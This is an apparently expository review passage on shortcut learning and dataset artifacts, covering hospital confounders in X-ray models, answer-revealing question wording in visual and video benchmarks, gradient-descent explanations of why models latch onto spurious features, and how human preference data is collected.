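Hospitals, and departments within them such as intensive care and outpatient clinics, differ in how their images look and in how many of their patients have a given disease. *RoentMod*, a paper on editing chest X-rays by computer, explains that a model can therefore use traces of the setting to predict the disease, such as the marker that shows which side of the X-ray is the patient's left.

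Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily this happens with a task that has no medical basis. They trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, and numbered more than 25,000 (Popular Science, *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*). The patients had reported their eating habits in surveys (Ocean State Media, *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research*).

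The networks reached an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.63 for refried beans and 0.73 for beer. For beer, the AUC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient who avoids beer higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The beer network put about 73 of every 100 such pairs in the right order, which is different from classifying 73% of patients correctly.

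A model can reach such values without any information about diet. Suppose two clinics each X-ray 1,000 patients, and 60% of patients at clinic A avoid beer but only 30% at clinic B do. A model recognises the clinic and gives everyone at clinic A the higher score. If one avoider and one drinker are picked at random, there is a 42% chance that the avoider comes from A and the drinker from B, in which case the model ranks them correctly. There is a 45% chance that both come from the same clinic, in which case their scores tie. The AUC is 0.42 plus half of 0.45, or about 0.65.

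Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, used the same network and collection of real X-rays to predict which clinical centre had taken an X-ray, and the predictions were right more than 95% of the time. Patients' characteristics and outcomes also differed considerably between centres, so a network could use signs of the centre to help predict them. The later study linked the food predictions to several such confounders, which are variables associated with both the image and the answer. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't*, published by Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, lists differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. The researchers also found that a network could learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

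Attempts to remove these cues had little success. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that when the team removed the influence of the machine's manufacturer or of the site, the networks picked up other patterns. Hill and colleagues concluded that preprocessing the images could not simply remove or correct the features behind the shortcuts. This is probably because the cues overlap. If a clinic buys new equipment in a certain year, the site, the machine and the date all leave related traces, so removing one leaves the others.

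The study doesn't show exactly how much each cue contributed. The researchers point out, in a passage quoted by Health Imaging, that a network that can learn to recognise the year of an X-ray doesn't necessarily use the year when it predicts something else. Some clues in the images also aren't collection artifacts. *RoentMod* notes that models can estimate a patient's age, sex and body size from X-rays. If beer drinking varies with any of these, part of the 0.73 could reflect a real-world correlation.

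### Fingerprints of individual machines

Researchers can show that a model uses a device cue by changing how strongly the device is associated with the disease in the training data. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) did this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* for a scanner that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves. The four machines they compared were the same make and model but differed in sensor noise, laser energy and which sensors were faulty.

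Bender and colleagues corrected patient images from two of the machines for the faults they knew of. A network could still identify which machine had produced an image, with an AUC of 1.0. It reached 0.89 when given only a 6 by 6 millimetre patch recorded at a single wavelength.

They then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. In one training set, the correlation between machine and disease was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If both machines had equal numbers of patients and half of all patients were ill, this would mean 75% of the patients on one machine were ill and 25% on the other. The classifier did well on test sets with the same correlation or a stronger one in the same direction. Its AUC fell steadily as the correlation in the test set weakened and then reversed. It also tended to label patients as ill if they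 were on the machine with the higher rate of illness in training, and as healthy if they were on the other.

When machine and disease were perfectly correlated in the training data, the predictions depended only on the machine. Bender and colleagues also trained a classifier on data in which the two were uncorrelated. It performed about equally well on all the test sets, even though its training images came from the same two machines.

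## How the wording of a question reveals the answer

People who write questions for a dataset can usually see the photograph, video or passage of text they are asking about. What they see affects what they ask, so a question can hint at its own answer. Much of the early evidence comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures.

### Questions written in front of the picture

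*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced a dataset of about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs. Mechanical Turk workers looked at a photograph and wrote a question to stump a "smart robot" that could already recognise objects and scenes. The instructions asked for questions that require the image. Ten other workers answered each question, and a model's answer earned full marks if at least three of them had given it.

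Workers writing questions about a picture have no reason to ask whether it contains a clock tower unless they see one, so the answer to such questions is nearly always "yes". *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) lists several such patterns.

| Start of the question | Common answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a clock" | yes | 98% |
| "Do you see a" | yes | 87% |
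| "Is the man standing" | no | 69% |
| "What sport is" | tennis | 41% |
| "How many" | 2 | 39% |

Workers could see the picture, which explains the first two rows well. Tennis probably leads because the collection contains many photographs of it, so that artifact originates in the images rather than the questions.

People who answered without the picture scored 40.8%, and a network given only the question scored 50.4%. With the picture, people scored 83.3% and the best network 57.8%. The people and the networks answered different parts of the test set, so the comparison is rough. Still, the network had an advantage because it had learned from the training set how often each answer follows each kind of question. For questions beginning "Is there", a network scored 86.5% without the picture and 86.4% with it. For "How many" questions, adding the picture lowered the score from 43.8% to 40.3%.

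### Two pictures for each question

Goyal and colleagues balanced the data question by question, because even if "yes" and "no" were equally common across the whole dataset, the answer to "Is there a clock" could still almost always be "yes". They showed workers a question, its answer and 24 pictures similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, pairs similar pictures that have different answers to the same question.

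Workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions. Some questions asked about an object so small in the original picture that similar pictures did not always contain it, and others had an answer that rarely varies, such as the colour of a banana. For about 9% of questions, the people who later answered for the new picture still mostly gave the old answer.

The network that received only the question scored 48.2% on the original data. When trained on the original data and tested on the balanced data, it scored 41.4%. Training and testing it on the balanced data raised the score only to 43.0%. The network can score above zero without seeing the pictures because it gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair, and that answer can be right for one of them.

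The accuracy of the strongest network that received the pictures fell from 60.4% to 54.2% when the test data changed. Retraining it on a balanced set of the original size raised its accuracy to 56.1%, so part of the drop was due to what it had learned from the unbalanced data.

### A test set with the usual answers reversed

In VQA v2, the training and test sets still have similar patterns of answers, so a model can still benefit from any skew that survived the balancing. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017, *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*) rearranged the data so that relying on such skews would hurt a model's performance. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, and placed each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. For example, if "What color" questions answered "white" go into the training set, those answered "black" may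 go into the test set. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

A model that looks at the picture should still recognise a black dog when most training answers were "white". But accuracy fell from 59.7% on VQA v2 to 36.3% on its rearranged version for the strongest network that received the pictures, and from 43.0% to 16.0% for the question-only network. On yes/no questions, the accuracy of the network with pictures fell from 77.9% to 41.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it was often repeating the usual training answer.

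VQA-CP became a standard test for methods meant to reduce this reliance, but its construction introduced a new regularity. If "yes" is the usual training answer to a type of question, "no" is the usual test answer. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that exploited this regularity without using the picture. It counted how often each answer had followed a question's first few words in training, then drew an answer at random with the odds inverted, so that rare answers became likely. The program scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on questions about numbers, while the best published methods in the paper's comparison reached 72.8% and 31.1%. It scored almost nothing on all other questions, because there were too many possible answers.

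They also blocked the top-ranked answer of an ordinary trained network, so that it gave its second-ranked answer instead. Its score on the yes/no test questions rose from 43.0% to 82.4%. On held-out questions with the training set's pattern of answers, the score fell from 79.5% to 44.1%, so the network had not gotten better at using pictures.

Most published methods depended on the reversal, some by design. Others may have exploited it unintentionally, because VQA-CP had no separate validation set and their developers chose settings by the test score. Developers also tended to check a method's ordinary performance after retraining it on VQA v2, where answers are more evenly distributed, and this hid the loss in accuracy. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both ordinary and shifted data, and varying the type and degree of shift in new tests so that it is harder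 to anticipate.

### Current tests without the image or video

Models trained on much of the web can draw on far more knowledge to answer a question than the networks of 2015 could. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five current models 23,250 questions from 18 widely used image tests without the images, and sampled eight answers per question from each model. The models, mostly smaller versions such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a test about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers university subjects. The paper doesn't report chance levels, but chance is 25% for a question with four options, the usual format in both tests.

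Yuan and colleagues then removed every question that the models answered correctly without the image more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions. This eliminated 40.7% of the pool.

Video tests have the same problem. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models only the questions and answer options from three of these tests.

| Video test | Chance | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
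|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 25.0% | 48.2% | 58.2% |
| VideoMMMU | 9.8% | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| MMVU (multiple choice) | 19.8% | 57.1% | 63.4% |

To prevent this, VideoMME excluded questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Later models can answer many of the remaining questions without the video, so this kind of filter goes out of date.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40–60% of such questions from the text, but that is too high because it includes lucky guesses. If we correct for guessing as we did for SNLI, GPT-5's scores of 57.1% on MMVU and 48.2% on VideoMME would mean that about 47% and 31% of the questions, respectively, reveal their answer.

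Nor do all of these questions contain a collection artifact. Zhang and colleagues describe four ways in which a model can succeed without the video:

- The wording gives a clue. If the question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, "It becomes more colorful" is a safe choice.
- General knowledge is enough. A person descending a cliff probably relies on a rope.
- The other options are implausible. People pour cooking oil into a wok more often than onto the floor.
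- The model imagines a typical video and happens to be right, for example that a cat is grooming itself.

On VideoMMMU and MMVU, general knowledge was the most common of the four. A question that a well-informed person could answer without watching the video is a poor test of video understanding, even if its wording doesn't reveal the answer. A model's score without the video doesn't show whether it relied on the wording or on general knowledge. The Test-set Stress-Test, which a later section explains, helps to distinguish between knowledge a model already had and patterns it can learn from the test.

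Training data also contains such questions. GPT-5 Mini could answer 30.9% of a popular set of 263,000 video and image questions from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the other 69.1%, and it averaged 59.5% on the three video tests with 64 frames per video. The same starting model scored 57.2% without this training and 53.3% after training on the full set. The model trained on the full set was Video-R1, an existing model whose developers had also prepared data for a separate warm-up stage, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole difference.

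### Questions that cannot be answered

A model that answers questions about pictures should decline when the picture lacks the necessary information. To test this, researchers need unanswerable questions, which they often make by altering ordinary ones. The alteration can leave traces that reveal whether a question is labeled "answerable" or "unanswerable".

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, looked for such traces in several published tests. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text, either only the question with its options or only the image. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict the label.

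| How the designers made unanswerable items | Most frequent label | Question and options only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right option (MM-UPD) | 57.4% | 99.8% | 57.4% |
| Supplied options that do not fit (MM-UPD) | 50.0% | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| Paired the question with the wrong image (MM-UPD) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| Blanked out cells in a table (TUBench) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 99.7% |

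The clue is in whatever the designers changed. The classifier needed only the text when they had edited the options, and only the image when they had blanked out cells. In the third row, the mismatched images came from different sources, and the classifier could partly tell those sources apart, much as Liu and He's network did with whole collections.

These results don't all mean the same thing. If a question asks about a colour and every option is an animal, a careful reader can tell from the text that none of them fits. That is a legitimate way to do the task, although it doesn't test whether a model checks the picture. But a classifier that relies on a missing option or a standard phrase is using a cue that real users' unanswerable questions would not contain.

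Editing items does not always leave such clear clues in the wording. On UNK-VQA, another test made by editing questions and images, the classifier given only the text scored 54.0%, about the same as always choosing the more frequent label.

In their own test, He and Chen tried to avoid the problem by using unedited photographs. They had a language model generate about 30,000 candidate questions, then discarded those whose wording made the label easiest to predict. The text-only classifier scored 48.2% on the finished test set, close to the 50% expected by chance. But the classifier used to filter the questions was built on the same model as the text-only classifier, so this result mainly shows that the filter worked. A classifier built on a different model might still be able to predict the labels from the wording.

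### Answering from the options alone

The options in a multiple-choice test can also reveal the answer without the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes an experiment in which language models received the options and a few worked examples, but not the question. In 11 of 12 cases, they did significantly better than always choosing the most frequent answer. Larger models tended to score higher.

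This differs from the tests of natural language inference, in which researchers trained a classifier on thousands of hypotheses. A model can learn much less about a dataset's patterns from a few examples in a prompt, so the models must have already known most of what they used. They may have relied on a sense of style. If the test's designers take the right answers from one source and write the wrong ones separately, the right answers may read differently.

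Alternatively, the model may infer the question from the answer options. If the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane, the question probably asks for the capital of Australia, so Canberra is a sensible choice. This is abduction, or reasoning from evidence to the explanation that best accounts for it. A model that does this succeeds by using knowledge and inference rather than stylistic cues.

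The reply is a good defence of the model but a weaker defence of the test, because the test still hasn't shown that the model can read and answer the question. The inference also depends on how people write multiple-choice items. They choose wrong options that resemble the right one, which narrows down what the question could be.

Changing the question while keeping the same options would help show whether a model uses the question when given one. If the new question asks which of the four cities hosted the 2000 Olympics, the answer becomes Sydney, but a model that still guesses the question from the options will choose Canberra. *Artifacts or Abduction* recommends a format of this kind for new datasets, the Winograd pair, in which two almost identical items have the same options but different answers. VQA v2 follows a similar principle, but changes the picture instead of the question.

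### Changing only the phrasing

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied phrasing separately from pictures in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* They took 540 pictures and their questions from 21 public tests and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each picture. It wrote one by rewording the original question, another from simpler questions about details of the picture, a third from such simpler questions together with the original, and the last from the picture alone. The table averages the published scores of the six open-weight models that answered both with and without the pictures.

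| Version of the question | With the picture | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 6% |
| Rewritten original | 24% | 3% |
| Built from simpler questions | 33% | 6% |
| Built from simpler questions and the original | 39% | 8% |
| Written from the picture alone | 18% | 3% |

No model exceeded 10% on any version without the picture. Singla and colleagues conclude that models can't solve any sizable subset of the benchmark from the text alone. The models could answer only 6% of the original questions without the picture, so losing textual clues can explain little of the fall from 50% to 18%. This suggests that most of the fall comes from harder questions about the same pictures. Some of the questions may also have been flawed, since human reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's answers in the version written from the picture alone.

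The scores without pictures are far below the 66.7% on AI2D, one of the 21 sources. The way the models had to answer may explain much of the difference. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so scores below 10% suggest that the models mostly had no options to choose from or did not guess. A model that replies that it can't see a picture scores nothing, even if the question's wording contains a clue. The six models were also fairly small, and Singla and colleagues did not test the commercial models without pictures because of the cost.

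These models had not trained on the benchmark's questions either. The network in the original VQA experiments had to train on that dataset's questions to learn that those beginning with "Is there" are usually answered "yes". Gemini wrote all the new questions in this benchmark, and Proebsting and Poliak found that text written by a language model can be more repetitive than human writing. Training a question-only model on part of the benchmark would show whether Gemini's questions have learnable patterns of their own.

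## Why training picks up the artifact

In the photographs of cows and camels, the animal predicts the label more reliably than the background does, and a large network can detect the animal. Training still often produces a model that relies on the background. This is partly because of gradient descent, the standard training method, which starts from an untrained model and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples.

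### Two features in numbers

Logistic regression is simple enough to show the effect by hand. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Suppose each example has a label y and two features:

- The intended feature, x₁, always equals y.
- The artifact, x₂, equals 3y in 95% of examples and −3y in the other 5%, which are the exceptions.

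The artifact is less reliable than the intended feature but three times as large. In a photograph, the artifact might be a background that covers more of the picture than the animal does.

The score is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Multiplying it by the label gives the margin, ys, which is positive when the prediction is right. Training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)), a loss that shrinks as the margin grows. Each step of gradient descent changes the weight wⱼ in proportion to the average, over all examples, of

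y × xⱼ / (1 + e^(ys)).

If both weights start at zero, every margin is zero and the denominator is 2 for every example. The average of y × x₁ is 1, and the average of y × x₂ is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7. A first step of size 1 sets w₁ to 0.5 and w₂ to 1.35, so the artifact's weight is 2.7 times the other. The margin is now 0.5 + 3 × 1.35 = 4.55 for the ordinary examples and 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55 for the exceptions. The model therefore gets every exception wrong, as it would if it used only the artifact.

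With only these two features, further training corrects the problem. The denominator is now large for ordinary examples and close to 1 for exceptions, so each exception affects the weights about 93 times as strongly as an ordinary example. The exceptions lower w₂, while every example still raises w₁. Because w₁ grows without limit and w₂ settles near 0.49, the artifact's share of the score shrinks towards zero, and the model eventually classifies the exceptions correctly.

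### How memorised exceptions protect the artifact

Real inputs have far more than two features. Many are unrelated to the label but differ from one example to the next, so a model can use them to recognise individual training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a similar task with 298 added features of random noise in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their artifact had size 10 and was right 90% of the time, and the intended feature was again always right.

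A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but scored below 40% on test data in which the artifact was right only 10% of the time. It did well on new examples where the artifact agreed with the label, but got only about 30% right where the artifact disagreed. The training loss was almost zero, so incomplete training doesn't explain these errors.

The model had fitted the exceptions in its training data through their noise. To memorise one, it can add a small multiple of that example's noise values, with the sign of its label, to the noise weights. When the model scores the same example again, it multiplies each noise value by itself, and the 298 squares add up to about 298. For any other example, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, leaving a sum of around plus or minus 17. A change that raises the memorised example's margin by 4 therefore typically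 shifts another example's margin by only about 0.2. These shifts add up as the model memorises more exceptions, so memorising this way requires many noise features relative to the number of exceptions.

Once the model has memorised the exceptions, their margins are positive, so they no longer lower the artifact's weight much. The correction in the two-feature example depended on the exceptions lowering that weight. Reward models can also memorise exceptional comparisons, as a later section explains.

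Gradient descent favours such a solution because, with this loss, a linear model approaches the "max-margin" solution, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. An artifact of size 10 needs a weight of only 0.1 to add 1 to the margin, while the intended feature needs a weight of 1. Puli and colleagues proved that the artifact will very probably contribute more to the score than the intended feature if the artifact is large enough, the exceptions are few and there are enough noise features. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, as it did here.

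If their explanation is right, a different loss should help even if the data stay the same. They tried four losses that discourage very large margins, so that a model benefits less from using the artifact to fit ordinary examples. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. These are averages of only two runs, but all four losses also helped on a dataset of celebrity photographs and one of online comments. The training objective therefore contributes to the problem along with the artifact in the data.

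### Simpler features first

Neural networks also tend to learn simple features before complex ones, or instead of them, which researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested an extreme case in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Randomising the simple feature at test time reduced the networks' AUC to about 0.5, which is chance. Randomising all the complex features left it at 1.0, so the networks had not used them. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later formally defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

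In that experiment, the simple feature had no exceptions, so the networks could fit the training data using it alone. Most artifacts have exceptions. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes the early part of training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the more reliable feature later. In their task, the artifact was no simpler than the intended feature, since each was a single number. Simplicity can help explain which feature a network learns first, but memorisation better explains why the network keeps using an unreliable one.

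More complex artifacts seem to cause less harm. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) trained image classifiers on several datasets with known artifacts, and worst-group accuracy on new data was below 10% in several cases. The harm was milder when the artifact was more complex, such as a person's gender in photographs labelled by hair colour.

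### Word overlap in language inference

As in SNLI, a MultiNLI hypothesis made up entirely of the premise's words is usually entailed. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found 2,158 such cases where the premise entails the hypothesis and 261 where it does not. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle these with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. It would then have 128 exceptions, about 6% of the remaining cases, from which to learn that word overlap isn't enough.

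McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out whether models had learned the overlap rule. It contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. Half follow the rule or a narrower version of it, and half break it. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", even though both sentences use the same words. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, almost always answered "entailment". They mostly scored below 10% on pairs that break the rule, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every pair with swapped subjects and objects wrong.

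BERT probably could have told the subject from the object. Earlier work had found that it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the errors less severe. This suggests that training on MultiNLI had done too little to make the models use distinctions they could represent.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

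Models trained on the same data can learn different rules. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MultiNLI pairs, but their scores on the HANS pairs with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

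D'Amour and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for cases where the same data and training procedure could produce any of many equally accurate models. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about an architecture, because a model trained with a different random seed could behave quite differently.

### A capitalisation cue

When researchers add an artificial cue to a dataset, they can control how reliable the cue is. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) did this with SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews that people labelled positive or negative. Singh put negative training sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, then trained two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to predict the label.

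When trained without the capitalisation cue, Llama scored 93.2% on unaltered test sentences and Gemma scored 91.8%, so both could learn the task from the wording alone. When 99% of the training sentences had the cue, the models hardly needed the wording during training. Llama's score on unaltered sentences then fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing, and Gemma's fell to 60.2%. In separate runs with 10,000 training examples, Llama scored 69.6% and Gemma 61.2%, so Llama's exact score is uncertain, but the drop was large each time.

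An equally reliable cue can do much less damage. Singh also tried putting "Speaker 1:" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. With 10,000 examples, again 99% of them with the cue, Llama scored 86.0% and Gemma 88.2% on unaltered sentences. The models' internal activations still revealed each sentence's speaker label, so a model can represent an artifact without relying on it heavily. The direction that encoded the label was almost unrelated to the one that encoded sentiment, whereas the directions for capitalisation and sentiment overlapped.

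*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found similar selectivity in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. In one experiment, factual questions in the training data contained a tag associated with searching. The agents then made many unnecessary searches when the tag appeared in maths problems. In the reverse experiment, maths problems in the training data contained a tag associated with code, but adding that tag to factual questions hardly increased unnecessary code. The agents improved steadily at factual questions during training but very little at maths, which may explain why they learned only the first association.

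### Larger models and more data

A larger model can represent more complicated rules, and a larger dataset may contain more exceptions, so either might reduce reliance on artifacts. Larger models often score higher on HANS. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that accuracy rose with size when the prompt included worked examples. But they had not trained these models further on MultiNLI, so the result doesn't show whether a large model would resist an artifact in new training data.

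The prompt can reverse the effect of model size. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested three Llama 2 chat models on HANS pairs that break the overlap rule. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.3% and the 70-billion-parameter model 3.6%. When the examples included step-by-step reasoning, the smaller model scored 34.9% and the larger one 66.2%. GPT-4 scored at least 99% on these pairs with either kind of prompt, so this particular failure was already disappearing from the strongest models of the time.

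Evidence from image models suggests that data matter more than model size. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that match images to text, measuring overall accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two datasets with known artifacts. In CelebA, gender is correlated with hair colour, and in UrbanCars, the type of car is correlated with both the background and a second object. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 would mean that a larger model or dataset always goes with a higher score and 0 means no such trend.

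| | ImageNet, overall | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often differ in other ways too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger models scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the worst-performing UrbanCars group. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with the larger model doing better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so they show neither a reliable benefit from size nor a consistent harm.

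How training data is selected also seems to matter. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to filtering alone, but it may also reflect differences between the models.

In a controlled setting, extra capacity can help a model get past a shortcut. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. As a shortcut, the networks could check whether the largest number was odd or even, which gave the right answer in 90% of the training examples. In 23 of 30 runs, a two-layer network at some point correctly classified every test example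 where the shortcut failed, which the smallest one-layer network never did.

The likely mechanism resembles the correction in the two-feature example. Once the shortcut fits the ordinary examples, they have little further effect on the weights. Chou and Hoang found that the exceptions then affected the weights about 9 times as strongly as the ordinary examples in the one-layer network and 17 times as strongly in the two-layer one. Even then, only the larger network could usually learn the right rule. Chou and Hoang did not test the mechanism by intervening on it, and a task with five numbers leaves out most of what large models learn from real data.

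Large language models still learn accidental patterns from the data that developers use to turn them into assistants. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, whose developers published its training data. About 250 of the 940,000 examples correct a false assumption about an invention, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also rejects true assumptions, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. For three other accidental patterns, Murray and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same examples. All three versions had learned the patterns, though the smallest was affected most consistently.

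The researchers found similar errors in commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, answered that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. That model's training data are not public, so they could not trace the error to particular examples. They could, however, retrain Tülu 3 on altered data. It rejected fewer true claims about inventions when they removed the examples that reject false ones, or when they added examples that accept true ones. The added examples work as exceptions to the accidental rule, so new data need to contain such exceptions, which more of the same data would not supply.

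## How human feedback is collected and what that leaves in the data

Developers collect the prompts, responses and choices that make up preference data in three separate steps, and each step can leave its own artifacts. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(responses A and B | prompt) × Pr(choice | responses A and B, prompt)

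The vertical bar means "given". The first factor depends on who writes the prompts and what instructions they receive, the second on which language models answer, and the third on the raters and their task. The finished records combine all three, so a pattern from any step can look like a human preference.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes the different ways people rated responses for two of the best-known datasets. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowd workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. For Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, users of a public website vote on responses that usually come from two different models.

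### Which prompts people write

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to write prompts and rate the answers of 21 language models. They asked each person for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that reflected the person's values, and two on something controversial in their community or country.

These instructions shaped the prompts, much as sample questions shaped what crowd workers wrote for question-answering datasets. The request for controversy produced many prompts about abortion, gender identity and the Israel–Palestine conflict. Unguided conversations were more often about recipes, travel or popular culture. Kirk and colleagues wanted this because they were looking for subjects people disagree about.

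The mix of topics also affected which models people seemed to prefer. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, where more prompts concern coding and other practical tasks. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the difference in topics may explain this gap, though the participants and their incentives also differed. An overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many conversations of each kind the researchers asked for.

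### Which responses people can choose between

Raters can express a preference only for something that one response has and the other lacks. If both responses to every prompt are formal, the data can't show whether people would prefer informal ones. Movva and colleagues use "measurable preferences" for the features that vary between paired responses, and "expressed preferences" for the features that predict which response the rater chose.

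*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, adding more raters cannot reveal that some people would prefer a religious one.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had selected to cover a range of values, such as from traditional and religious to secular. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of them leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy. Only 41% of the people's preference scores fell within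 the models' range.

Drawing more samples from a model did little to widen that range. On average, a set of four responses sampled separately from one model included a traditional answer 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". A language model classified the answers for these comparisons, and it was right 80–91% of the time on responses whose values the researchers already knew. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the difference is large.

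At the start of each conversation in the Community Alignment dataset, one model wrote three responses together, and the fourth was a default response from Llama. PRISM's researchers had instead sampled each response separately, from up to four of 21 models. They told the models to write no more than 50 words so that length would not sway the raters, but longer responses still scored somewhat higher. After the first turn, PRISM participants saw two responses from the model they had rated highest, so the responses differed less.

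| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

When only one person compares two responses to a prompt, nobody can tell whether a surprising choice reflects that person's taste or a difference most people would notice.

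### Finding the differences without a list of suspects

Researchers who analyse preference data usually decide in advance which features to look for, such as length or politeness. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds features automatically.

The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. The individual numbers in this difference have no clear meaning, so Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few features. Their network had 32 features, with about four active for a typical pair. Keeping so few active makes it more likely that each feature represents one recognisable contrast.

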